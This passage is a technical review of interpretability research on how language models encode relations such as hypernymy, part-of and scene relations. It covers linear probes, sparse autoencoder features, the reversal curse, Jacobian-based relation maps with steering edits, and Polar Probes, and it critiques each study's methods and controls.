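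Random sampling could easily produce such a difference. Suppose *person* has 400 direct hyponyms in WordNet and *spoon* has 4. If we pick concepts at random and look up their hypernyms, we reach *person* 100 times as often as *spoon*, but if we pick general words at random and then choose one hyponym for each, we reach both equally often. Training the probe on every pair in both orders would remove this sampling difference and show whether any asymmetry between hypernymy and hyponymy remains.

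### What the probe may be reading

A probe could pass the reversal test perfectly without detecting a relation between the two words. It could combine two simpler facts, that the words are about similar things and that the first word is general. General words tend to be more frequent and more abstract, and a probe can learn to detect such properties in words it has never seen. The unrelated pairs don't rule this out, because Diera and Scherp didn't select them to contain one general and one specific word. A better control would include pairs in which the general word is close in topic to the specific word but doesn't cover it, such as *reptile* and *dog*. A model that represents the relation should distinguish this pair from *mammal* and *dog*.

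Averaging over tokens makes the result harder to interpret. These models process text from left to right, so the activation at A can't depend on B. In "The word A relates to B", only the activation at B can reflect how the two words are related, and averaging mixes it with the earlier activations. The probe may be adding up separate information about A and B, even if no single activation represents the relation. Probing only the activation at B would be a more direct test.

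The probe's accuracy on Llama also depended on the sentence used. Averaged over layers and relations, it fell from 0.72 to 0.47 with a new template, "A occurs with B", and to 0.55 with the two words alone. At the best layer, accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 with the new template and fell to 0.74 with the two words alone. Diera and Scherp take this to mean that the information is mostly still there but the probe is no longer calibrated to read it. That is plausible for the best layers, although the figures don't separate hypernymy and hyponymy from the easier relations.

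### Injecting and removing features

Diera and Scherp also asked whether a small part of an activation is enough to carry a relation. They trained a probe on sparse autoencoder features and ranked the features by the size of their weights in the probe. For Llama, they kept the top 256 of 32,768 features for each relation.

To test sufficiency, they injected a relation's features into the representations of unrelated pairs and measured how many more of these pairs the probe assigned to that relation. To test necessity, they set the features to zero in pairs that did have the relation and measured how often the probe's answer changed from correct to incorrect. In both tests, the probe's only possible answers were the four relations. The margin is the probe's score for the relation minus its highest score for any other relation, in standardised units.

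| Llama 3.1 8B | Hypernymy | Hyponymy |
|---|---|---|
| Injecting: increase in share assigned to the relation | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Injecting: change in margin | +3.07 | +2.97 |
| Removing: share of pairs that lose the correct answer | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Removing: change in margin | −0.18 | −0.94 |

They conclude that Llama stores hypernymy redundantly, across many features, and hyponymy compactly, in a few. For example, suppose ten features each add 1 to the hypernymy score, four each add 1 to the hyponymy score, and a score of 3 is enough for the probe to predict either relation. Injecting four features is then enough for either relation. Removing four leaves hypernymy with a score of 6, which is still enough, but hyponymy with 0.

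The evidence for this difference comes almost entirely from the margins. The shares of lost answers are already close, at 0.35 for hypernymy and 0.41 for hyponymy, and an answer can be lost only if the probe first had it right. Using the earlier accuracies of 0.75 and 0.84 as a rough guide to how many it had right, removing the features overturned about 47% of the correct answers for hypernymy and 49% for hyponymy.

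A bigger problem is that the same kind of probe both selects the features and measures the effect of changing them. Suppose a probe's score for hypernymy is 3 times one feature plus 0.1 times another. Adding 1 to the first feature raises the score by 3, and adding 1 to the other raises it by 0.1, whether or not the language model uses either feature. So it is unsurprising that randomly chosen features had less than 10% of the effect of the selected ones. The results show how the probe's evidence is spread over features. They vary between models, and in GPT-2 injection shifted at most 9% of pairs.

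Diera and Scherp state that they measured effects on the probe, not on the model's output. A new probe might still succeed after the removal, because Jiang found that new probes could regain the original accuracy after an edit of this kind. To test whether Llama itself uses the features, researchers could remove them while the model completes "A dog is a kind of" and check whether *animal* becomes less likely. They should also test larger and newer models, because two of the three here are tiny and the third dates from 2024.

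### Why cosine similarity missed what the probe found

Cosine similarity can't detect the direction of a relation, and Diera and Scherp found that it also fails on symmetric relations. They compared words from synonym and antonym pairs, without the template sentences, in the embedding, middle and final layers. In GPT-2 and Llama, average similarities became nearly identical for all the groups, apart from a slight difference at Llama's final layer. The probe still recognised antonyms almost perfectly from Llama's representations.

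One likely reason is that activations share a large common component. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but a probe that uses the second coordinate can tell them apart. If we subtract their average, (100, 0), the cosine becomes −1. Diera and Scherp centred and rescaled every coordinate before training their probes, but they don't describe doing so for the cosines. Their result is good evidence against using raw cosine similarity to look for relations, but centred cosines might have done better. The probe also had an advantage because its input came from a sentence containing both words.

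### Facts that models learned in one direction

In these experiments the model sees both words. Recalling one from the other is harder, and a model may manage it in only one direction because of the order of the training text, not because of logic. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the training facts put the description first, the largest version, given the description, produced the right name for 96.7% of prompts. When the facts put the name first, its accuracy on the same task was 0.0%, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

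A similar pattern appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given one of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. GPT-4 easily reversed such facts when they were in the prompt.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the usual explanation for the reversal curse, which is that learning to predict the next token from "A is B" reinforces predicting B from A, but not A from B. A model can therefore have a strongly one-way representation of a relation that holds in both directions. For example, if Daphne Barrington is the director, then the director is Daphne Barrington. So showing that a model treats a relation asymmetrically isn't enough to show that it has learned the relation's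 logical direction.

Reversing an is-a fact means changing the relation as well as swapping the terms, so "gruds are a type of abmes" becomes "abmes include gruds". *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested such reversals with a hierarchy of 110 real categories under invented names. After training on the hierarchy, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the correct reversals more often than chance. It did better still with the training documents in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts may have helped. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can also use the wings to infer that eagles are a type of bird. A rich hierarchy may therefore make reversal easier through association, even if the model hasn't learned that "type of" and "include" are inverses.

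The problem persists in recent open models. Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, found that four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rarely named a person's child when given the parent, but they could often recognise the child from a list of 64 names. Choosing the name for which the parent's name best completed "[child]'s parent is" gave a correct child 88% of the time. Choosing the name that best completed "[parent]'s child is" did so 73% of the time, even with a correction for how common each name was.

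The children in that test all had Wikipedia articles. When Seo and Lim switched to well-known parents with obscure children, the sentence starting with the parent worked better. They suggest that texts about a famous person tend to make that person the subject, so models have more evidence for sentences that begin with that person. The two sets of facts also differed in era and kinds of names, so fame may not fully explain the result.

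### Whether reversal produces a single fact

Several training methods reduce the reversal curse, and researchers have begun to examine what these methods change inside the model. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) trained models to fill in hidden words as well as to predict the next one. BERT correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about the invented celebrities, and Gemma-3 4B correctly answered 45.0%. Accuracy fell to 0% when training never hid the name that answers the reversed question.

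Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared activations just before the answer. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and in Gemma a linear probe couldn't distinguish the step between them from the step between two unrelated facts. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model stores two separate entries instead of one fact that it can read in either direction. Some distance is expected because the model is about to give different answers, and a nonlinear link is still possible. But the probe result is evidence against a simple, reusable "reverse this" operation.

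Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the difficulty to how models represent entities. A model represents Mary in its lower layers when it reads her name, and in its upper layers when it is about to produce it. They conjecture that training fails to tie these two representations together. In support of this, ordinary transformers learned to reverse unseen facts when each person and relation was given a single vector instead of a name to spell out. If the conjecture is right, models may lack a single distinct representation of an entity, even when they answer questions about it correctly in one direction.

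Small models can sometimes learn an invertible relation. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models with 206 million parameters on facts about 1,000 artificial families. For half of the families, they left out who was whose father or mother. With a strong enough penalty on large weights, some models inferred the missing facts almost perfectly, while others trained with the same settings failed.

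In a successful model, a bilinear probe could identify relations with over 95% accuracy in the middle layers. The probe multiplies coordinates of one person's activation by coordinates of the other's and takes a weighted sum of the products. As a toy example, suppose Emily is (1, 0), Julian is (0, 1), and the score for "the husband of s is o" is the first coordinate of s times the second coordinate of o. The score is 1 for "the husband of Emily is Julian" and 0 for "the husband of Julian is Emily". Swapping the two coordinates in this formula gives the score for *wife*. In the trained model, making the same swap in the full table of weights for *husband* also worked for *wife*.

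The bilinear form shows how activations could support a relation with both a direction and a usable inverse. When Kim and colleagues edited the stored fact of who someone's husband was, models with this structure also updated related facts, such as who the children's father was, while models without it mostly did not. They say they don't know whether large pretrained models have the same structure.

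It's also unclear how far training data can solve the problem. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data and raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on reversal tasks from near zero to about 50%. They assume in their theoretical model that a relation and its inverse point in opposite directions. But when Seo and Lim tried the same kind of data on facts about parents and children, 1.3% of the answers were correct, and training a model to predict words in any order gave 1.8%. Models learned to answer once Seo and Lim trained them directly on reversed facts.

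### Relations in the arrangement of concepts

Most of these studies look for a relation in the activations for a particular pair or fact. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, looked instead at how whole groups of concepts are arranged. They asked, for example, whether phrases such as "icy water" and "boiling water" are arranged similarly to temperatures in degrees.

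They represented each concept by the average activation over texts that express it, minus the average over texts that don't. They call the difference between two such vectors a move. The move from icy to boiling water should match the move from 1 to 100 °C. They tested this indirectly, by measuring how similar each water move was to every other water move, doing the same for the temperature moves, and checking whether the two sets of similarities had the same ranking.

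In Gemma 2 2B, the rank correlation was 0.62. Shuffling the labels gave 0.31 on average, which is above zero because two moves that share an endpoint are similar whatever the labels are. Only 5% of shuffles exceeded 0.41. The matching moves were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.07, so the two groups have a similar arrangement but don't share a single "warmer" direction. Sparse autoencoder features did not show the connection either, as none of the 20 strongest features for "boiling water" were among the 20 strongest for 100 °C.

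Temperature is an ordered scale, so some agreement might come from neighbours on the scale being close together. The metaphors that Cowley and colleagues tested are more informative. Words for war and for argument, such as *attack* and *criticise*, had matching arrangements at all four layers tested, even though the texts used *attack* only in its literal sense. The same was true of words for size and importance, and both results held in two 32-billion-parameter models. The match between food and ideas was fragile, and only 2 of 10 pairs of professions had clearly matching arrangements. For the metaphors, the cosines between matching moves were low, at 0.07 to 0.25, but higher than shuffling would produce. A weak shared direction may therefore explain part of the agreement.

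These links are between separate domains and are not is-a relations. The agreement is also symmetric, because war matches argument exactly as well as argument matches war. Cowley and colleagues cite Park and colleagues and take it as established that models encode hypernymy geometrically. They leave open whether a model uses the arrangements they found. Their method could be applied to hierarchies by comparing moves such as *poodle* to *dog* and *dog* to *animal* with the corresponding moves among plants. Shuffling labels only among concepts at the same level would then test whether the match depends on which concept falls under which, or only on how general each one is.

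## Linking specific concepts to general ones in the middle layers

By the middle layers of a language model, the activation for "Tokyo" carries much information about the city, including its country. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues looked for a linear map from that activation to the one for "Japan". They then ran the map in reverse to make a model answer as if a city were in a different country, and checked whether its answer about the continent changed too. Their method uses activations and can handle names that span several tokens, while Park and colleagues studied the unembedding vectors of single tokens.

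The hierarchies in the study mix two relations, is-a (a panther is a mammal) and part-of (Tokyo is part of Japan). Only the first is containment between concepts. Both relations are directional and transitive, so the same tests apply to both. But the most detailed results are about places, so they concern part-of rather than is-a.

### From Tokyo to Japan and back

The method comes from work on facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* that a single linear map can often turn the subject's activation into approximately the activation from which the model predicts the object. For 48% of the 47 relations they tested, a map reproduced the model's predictions for most subjects. The maps did much worse on the subject's starting vector, so the earlier layers must add most of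 the information. Some relations, such as company to chief executive, had no good map even for facts that the model predicted correctly.

To estimate a map, let s be the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" at an earlier layer, and let o be the activation for "Japan" at a later one. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues used layers 12 and 21 of 32. If we nudge each coordinate of s slightly and record how fast each coordinate of o moves, we get a table of rates called the Jacobian, J. It differs from city to city, so the method averages over several examples:

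W = average of J

b = average of (o − J s)

o ≈ W s + b

Suppose the model computed o = s² from a single number. The slope is 2 at s = 1 and 6 at s = 3, and averaging the tangent lines at these points gives W = 4 and b = −5. At s = 2 the map gives 3, close to the true 4, but at s = 10 it gives 35 instead of 100. The map is only useful if the model's computation is nearly linear over the range of children.

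Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, turned the map around to get a direction for each object. For a parent such as Japan, this is

v(Japan) = average of W†(o − b), rescaled to length 1

Here W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only the strongest directions. If W doubled one coordinate and shrank another to a hundredth of its size, a full inverse would multiply the second coordinate by 100, turning an error of 0.1 into an error of 10. The approximate inverse avoids this by ignoring such weak directions. In Llama 2 7B, Chanin and colleagues got the best results by keeping about 200 of the 4,096 directions.

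To read a child's parent, we take the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's activation h. To steer the model from Japan to France, we change the activation at the last token of "Tokyo":

new h = h + β |h| (v(France) − v(Japan))

The constant β is small, but the edit applies at every layer, so its effects can add up. The edit succeeds if the model then gives "France" a higher score than "Japan".

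### How well the maps work

Sakata and colleagues applied this method to whole hierarchies of locations, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics in Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. For each model, they kept only the links it got right in multiple-choice questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the location tree had 5 continents, 22 regions, 168 countries and about 25,000 places. They estimated a separate map for each level of each domain, 12 in all.

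They tested the maps on whole held-out subtrees. This is stricter than holding out single concepts, but it doesn't show that the method can find parents by itself. Chanin and colleagues point out that finding a parent's direction requires at least one example of that parent.

The table gives averages over the five domains for Llama 3.1 8B. The support vector machine is a standard linear classifier, and input averaging uses the mean activation of a parent's children as its direction. Side effects are answers about other concepts that were correct before the edit and wrong after it.

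| Method | Reading accuracy | Steering success | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Input averaging | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The linear map steers much better than the support vector machine and does only slightly more damage. Its steering success ranged from 0.33 for research topics to 0.68 for locations.

Random edits of the same length succeeded at a rate of only 0.0014, so the size of the edit alone doesn't explain the result. But this is a weak control, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction the model uses.

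A steering score reflects the format of the prompt as well as the edit. When the researchers replaced multiple-choice questions with plain statements of the form "X is a Y" or "X is part of Y", average steering success in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.56 to 0.80, while reading accuracy rose only from 0.75 to 0.79.

A small nonlinear network trained to predict the parent's activation reached an accuracy of only 0.34. This doesn't show that the relation is linear, because the network had to learn from examples, whereas the Jacobian comes directly from the model's computation. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) call the Jacobian method a crude approximation. They instead trained a linear probe to match the probabilities that a model gives to each possible answer. The probe found linear relations that the Jacobian method had missed, so a relation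 may be linear even when the Jacobian predicts it poorly.

### Whether the map encodes "part of"

The method also maps Miles Davis to the trumpet, so it is not specific to hierarchies. The researchers set the direction from child to parent by choosing the input and the output. An accurate map therefore shows that a child's activation contains information about its parent, but not that the model represents the link as containment.

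The map may not even be specific to its relation. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Many maps were interchangeable. For example, the maps for the typical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic worked about equally well on each other's subjects. The researchers conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country of X", which covers both capital cities and foods. They found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. A map that takes both Tokyo and sushi to Japan does not encode "is part of", because sushi is not part of Japan.

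Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, suggest that a map's success depends largely on what is already prominent in the subject's activation. On OLMo-3-7B, the maps' predictions matched the model's answers 87.5% of the time for a country's capital, but only 7.5% for a person's father. To explain such differences, they built a readout from the prompt "{} is known for", which uses no information about the relation. Across 28 relations, the higher this readout ranked the model's answers, the better the relation's own map worked (rank correlation 0.74).

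The model also wrote freely about 24 cities and mentioned the right country for 96% of them. Tokyo's parent may therefore be easy to read partly because Japan is one of the most prominent things associated with Tokyo. Prominence is only part of the explanation, because the correlation leaves much of the variation unexplained. But because prominence may contribute, evidence for a hierarchy has to come from how several links fit together.

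### Separate subspaces with a similar shape

If a model had one general operation for finding a parent, the same map should work for cities, companies and animals. Sakata and colleagues tested this by sharing maps more or less widely in Llama 3.1 8B:

| One map for | Reading accuracy | Steering success |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| each level, across domains | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| each domain, across levels | 0.72 | 0.51 |
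| each level of each domain | 0.75 | 0.56 |

A single map reads parent concepts fairly well, but steering works much better with a separate map for each domain. When maps were trained on one domain and tested on another, reading accuracy often remained fairly high, but steering success dropped sharply and was close to zero for some pairs of domains.

These failures are a stricter control than random directions because the edits use real parents and a real map but still have little effect in the wrong domain. They are also evidence against the model using one general "parent of" operation in every domain.

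The strongest input directions of each map span a subspace, and the study measures how much of one domain's subspace lies inside another's. An overlap of 1 means the two are identical, and 0 means every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. A floor and a wall, for example, share one of their two directions, so their overlap is 0.5. The overlap was consistently lower between domains than within them. Reading and steering worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions, so each domain needs only a small part of the full space.

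Within these subspaces, the parents seem to be arranged similarly across domains. In plots of the parents' directions, concepts from the same subtree cluster together, and within a subtree they tend to separate by level. To compare domains without matching particular concepts, Sakata and colleagues used persistent homology, which grows a ball around every point and records the sizes at which clusters merge and loops appear or vanish. Sets of points with similar records have similar shapes. The distance between records averaged 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a baseline of random vectors or nouns from ordinary text.

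This evidence is weak because the two sets of points were processed differently. The points for the hierarchical domains were passed through an inverted map and averaged over examples, while those for the nouns were raw activations. The hierarchical domains might therefore resemble each other because they were processed the same way. A better baseline would sort random nouns into invented categories and apply the same steps to them. Persistent homology also ignores labels, so two domains could have the same shape even if their parents and children were in completely different places.

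### What happens to the ancestors

The most informative experiment is to edit only a concept's direct parent and then test the levels above it. If we move Tokyo from Japan to France, its region should change from Eastern Asia to Western Europe, and its continent from Asia to Europe. If we move it to China instead, the region and continent should stay the same.

Sakata and colleagues edited the activation for the city and asked the model about each level in a separate prompt, with eight worked examples to show which level they wanted. Where a label should change, the edit succeeded if the new label scored above the old one. Where an ancestor should stay the same, its label had to score above all other options.

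In one edit, the researchers moved Tiberias, a city in Israel, to Morocco using only the directions for the two countries. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 8B scored Morocco above Israel, Northern Africa above Western Asia, and Africa above Asia.

Such complete successes were not typical. The next table gives success rates for 361 places in the same model.

| What should change | Country | Region | Continent |
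|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.42 | 0.85 (stays) | 0.85 (stays) |
| Country and region | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.85 (stays) |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The 0.85 means little by itself, because an edit that does nothing also preserves the ancestors. Without any edit, the success rate for preserving ancestors was between 0.59 and 1.00, depending on the model, domain and level. Input averaging preserved ancestors slightly better than the linear map in this experiment, probably because it changed so little. Comparing results within the table is more informative, because the same kind of edit changed the continent in 63% of cases where it should have and kept the right continent in 85% of cases where it should not have changed. The support vector machine scored only 0.14, 0.33 and 0.37 when all three levels had to change.

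Across the five domains, Llama 3.1 8B made 1,400 of the 4,035 required changes. In 86% of the failures, its top answer was the same before and after the edit, so most of the failed edits seem to have been too weak rather than directed at the wrong concept. Edits worked slightly better for popular entities, with a correlation of 0.22 between success and Wikipedia page views.

### A parent that can be read but hardly changed

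Models with similar reading accuracy can differ widely in steering success. Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B had average reading accuracies of 0.74 and 0.75, but steering success of 0.35 and 0.56. Judged by the probe alone, the two models would seem to represent hierarchies about equally well. Qwen3 14B's gap between reading and steering was much wider for organisms, with a reading accuracy of 0.76 and a steering success of 0.12.

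In the experiment on ancestors, 82% of edits in Qwen3 14B succeeded when they moved an organism to another parent under the same grandparent, but only 2% succeeded when the new parent was in a different branch. The directions evidently affect the model's predictions, but the effect depends on how far across the tree the edit moves the organism. If most targets in the main steering test were in other branches, this would explain much of the low average.

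The prompt format also matters here. Input averaging steered Qwen3 14B's answers about organisms in 15% of cases with multiple-choice prompts and 54% with plain statements. Even in the main test, where the success rate was low, edits with the linear map improved the new parent's average rank among the answer choices from 4.90 to 3.08. They often raised the new parent's score, but not above the old parent's.

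Earlier studies found similar gaps. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from BERT's activations and measured the damage to its predictions. The damage did not correlate with how well a probe could read the property. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that the accuracy of grammar probes on 32 models did not clearly predict how well the models distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

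One possible explanation is that edits to the middle layers come too late. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits had a success rate of 0.40 when limited to layers 1 to 10, 0.04 for layers 12 to 21, and 0.002 for layers 21 to 30. The map reads the parent from layer 12, so the parent is still easy to read where changing it has almost no effect. By then, attention has probably copied the relevant information to later positions in the text, so successful probes in the middle layers may pick up information that the model has already passed on. Chanin and colleagues likewise found that directions from earlier layers steered better, while those from later layers read better, up to layer 19.

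Instruction tuning can widen the gap between reading accuracy and steering success. Sakata and colleagues compared the two Llama models with their instruction-tuned versions. Reading accuracy was 0.04 to 0.05 lower in the tuned versions, and steering success was 0.07 to 0.10 lower.

A failed edit does not prove that a model ignores the information. The model may store a second copy elsewhere, as in Jiang's experiments with deleted directions, or the edit may be too small. Reading accuracy can't distinguish between these possibilities.

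### Why consistent ancestors do not require a stored tree

In a symbolic tree, Tiberias would link to Israel, Israel would link to Western Asia, and so on. A program would find the continent by following the links, so replacing the first link with one to Morocco would change every answer that depends on it. If the model worked this way, the continent should change only when the country does.

The results show the opposite pattern. When all three levels had to change, the country changed in 30% of cases and the continent in 63%, so in at least 33% of cases the continent changed but the country did not. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the direct parent changed in 2% of cases and the grandparent in 80%, so in at least 78% of cases the grandparent changed but the parent did not. That test included only 50 organisms, but the difference is too large to be due to sampling chance.

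A simpler mechanism could produce both the successes and the mismatches. Suppose the direction for a country is roughly the sum of a part for its continent, a part for its region and a part of its own. Then

v(Morocco) − v(Israel) ≈ (Africa − Asia) + (Northern Africa − Western Asia) + (Morocco's own part − Israel's own part)

Adding this vector changes all three levels at once, without following any links. For a move from Japan to China, the parts for Asia and Eastern Asia cancel, so the edit leaves the region and continent unchanged. Suppose instead that the model initially scores Israel 6 points above Morocco, Western Asia 4 points above Northern Africa, and Asia 3 points above Africa. An edit that shifts each comparison 5 points toward the African option would change the region and continent but not the country, so the model would place the city in both Israel and Africa.

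This additive structure would still be a kind of hierarchical representation, similar to the one Park and colleagues proposed for unembedding vectors. But it stores each ancestor's contribution separately in the child's activation, and nothing forces them to be consistent.

The averages give only a range for the share of places that followed the new path completely. That share was between 0% and 30% when all three levels had to change, and between 12% and 42% when only the country had to change. Sakata and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that an edit rewrites a complete tree for any one item, or that its effect passes step by step through the ancestors. Their trees also allow only one parent per concept, whereas a person can be both a scientist and a novelist.

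Reporting the results for each place would help distinguish stored links from separate contributions. Stored links would be favoured if the region nearly always changed when the country did and rarely otherwise, and separate contributions if the region changed about as often whether or not the country did. The mismatches might also come partly from the prompts, since each level has its own question and worked examples.

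Inherited properties would provide another test. *TAXI* (2024), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's knowledge, changes an entity's category, such as a pitbull's from dog to cat, and then checks properties that should change with it, such as barking. The same could be done for Tiberias by asking about its currency after an edit places it in Morocco. A stricter test would edit the model's knowledge of Morocco itself, placing it in Europe, and then ask which continent a Moroccan city is in without naming the country. If the model follows stored links, it should answer Europe.

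## Relations that a model learns from the prompt

A model may learn that Tokyo is in Japan from training text that repeats the fact many times. But if a prompt describes a new scene in which a ball lies to the left of a plane, the model can't have memorised the arrangement. It has to represent the relation as it processes the prompt and track which object has which role. Researchers have found directions in activations that correspond to relations of this kind, and others that correspond only to the order in which facts appear in the prompt.

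### From parse trees to directed relations

This line of work began with grammar. In "The cats in cities chase the mice", *cats* is the subject of *chase*, so a parse tree links the two words directly. *Cities* stands next to *chase* but is two steps away in the tree, because it attaches to *cats*. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a linear map B that turns these steps into distances between activations h:

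steps between words i and j ≈ |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|²

Hewitt and Manning found such maps for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines. This distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which word depends on which. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) explains that Hewitt and Manning needed a separate probe for a word's depth in the tree to supply the direction.

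*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) combines both kinds of information in one map, called a Polar Probe. Distance still shows whether two words are linked, while the direction from one word to the other shows the type of link. All subject links should point the same way, and links of other types should be at right angles to them. In tests, two links of the same type were better aligned than two of different types 95% of the time, compared with 74% for the structural probe and 50% for a Polar Probe fitted to an untrained network.

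*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found that both probes are biased towards linking words that stand close together. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", for example, the Polar Probe tended to link the verb to *cabinet* as well as to its subject, *keys*.

### Distance for whether, direction for which

Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, applied the same idea to what a text describes. Their probe computes a difference vector for each pair of entities:

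δ = B(hᵢ − hⱼ)

It also learns one vector p for each type of relation, such as "right of". Training minimises the sum of two errors:

error = (1 − rank correlation of distances) + 5 × average of (cos(δ, p) − target)²

The rank correlation compares the lengths of the difference vectors with the number of links between the entities in the described scene. The target is 1 if entity i has the given relation to entity j, −1 if j has it to i, and 0 if another type of relation links them. This part of the error counts only pairs that the text links directly.

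A prompt might describe a scene with three entities: "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." The probe might put the ball at (0, 0), the plane at (1, 0) and the shirt at (0, 1), with "right of" as (1, 0) and "above" as (0, 1).

| Difference | Vector | Length | Links apart | Cosine with "right of" | Cosine with "above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plane − ball | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
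| ball − plane | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| shirt − ball | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| plane − shirt | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 2 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The lengths rank the pairs correctly, and the signs show that the plane is to the right of the ball. The arrangement also places the plane below and to the right of the shirt, which the text never stated.

Because difference vectors add, this code makes every relation look transitive. If x is greater than y and y is greater than z, the vector from z to x also points in the "greater" direction, which is correct. But if the pilot follows the teacher and the teacher follows the farmer, the vector from the farmer to the pilot also points in the "follows" direction, although the pilot may not be following the farmer. Only the larger distance between the two indicates that the text didn't link them.

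### What the Polar Probe recovered

The study used five kinds of graphs: variables ordered by size, objects on a grid, people who follow or help each other, family trees, and metro maps. For each kind, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on 30 graphs, each described in 20 ways, and tested it on 50 new graphs.

To rule out word order as an explanation, they shuffled the sentences and chose at random between equivalent forms, such as "James is the dad of Joseph" and "Joseph is the son of James". Each description ended with a list of the entities in a fixed order, as in "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?", and the probe used only the activations at these final names. Entities mentioned together in the description were therefore not necessarily close together where the probe read them.

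In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe worked best around layers 12 to 15. The rank correlation with the true graph was about 0.80 for distances and 0.50 to 0.70 for relation types. Both were near zero for an untrained copy of the network. About 32 dimensions were enough for most of the performance, and two were enough for the relation type among ordered variables. Scores also rose with model size, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and during the training of OLMo-7B.

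The scores for relation types are hard to interpret because even a perfect arrangement would score below 1. The answer key gives 0 to every pair without a stated relation, but the plane and the shirt have cosines of 0.71 and −0.71. If the score covers all pairs, as the published definition implies, the arrangement in the table would get 0.86. A perfect arrangement of variables in a row would get 0.82 with three variables and 0.63 with five. Some of the reported decline in larger graphs therefore comes from the measure. But adding two entities more than halved the type score for social interactions and metro maps, so the probe probably lost information about these graphs.

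The probe's scores fell only modestly when the relations were reworded. They fell much more with new entity names but stayed well above chance, so the probe had partly adapted to the 13 names used in training. In family trees, the relation type was already fairly readable in early layers, probably because a name like Amelia suggests a mother rather than a father.

There is some evidence that Llama uses this structure. When the probe's relation directions were less accurate, the model gave lower scores to correct answers about the graph. Errors in distance were not linked to lower scores. Adding a relation vector to the activation of the correct entity raised the probability of the correct answer in the middle layers. Subtracting the vector lowered it.

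This intervention is less conclusive than it looks. One question was "Which variable is immediately greater than y?" If x is the answer, pushing it a full step further in the "greater" direction should put it two steps above y, so it would no longer be immediately greater. Unless the push was very small, a higher probability for x suggests that the model responds to the general direction rather than the exact position. Diego-Simón and colleagues compared pushes in opposite directions, but a push of the same length in a random direction would also have been a useful control. A stricter test would move a different entity to one step above y and check whether it became the answer.

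### Relations that do not fit in flat space

Diego-Simón and colleagues call a graph Euclidean if it can be placed in a flat space with its distances and directions preserved. They classify family trees and metro maps as non-Euclidean, which follows from a short geometric argument.

Suppose James and Emily have the same mother, Amelia, and the same father, Joseph. James must lie on the line through Amelia in the "mother" direction and on the line through Joseph in the "father" direction. These lines cross at only one point, and Emily must lie there too, so the brother and sister are at the same point. If all steps of one type have the same length, the order of steps also makes no difference, so going to the mother and then to her father leads to the same point as going to the father and then to his mother.

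The relation "sibling of" can't have a direction. If Emily is James's sibling, James is also Emily's, so the same vector would have to point both ways. The researchers therefore used this relation only for distances.

On a metro map, straight-line distance does not always match the number of steps between stops. Suppose two lines cross at right angles and all stops are equally spaced. A stop three steps from the crossing is also at a straight-line distance of 3. Two stops on different lines, each two steps from the crossing, are four steps apart but only 2.83 apart in a straight line, so the pair that is further apart by metro is closer in the flat space. Large grid layouts have the same problem because the study counts distance along links there too, so the boundary between the study's two groups is not sharp.

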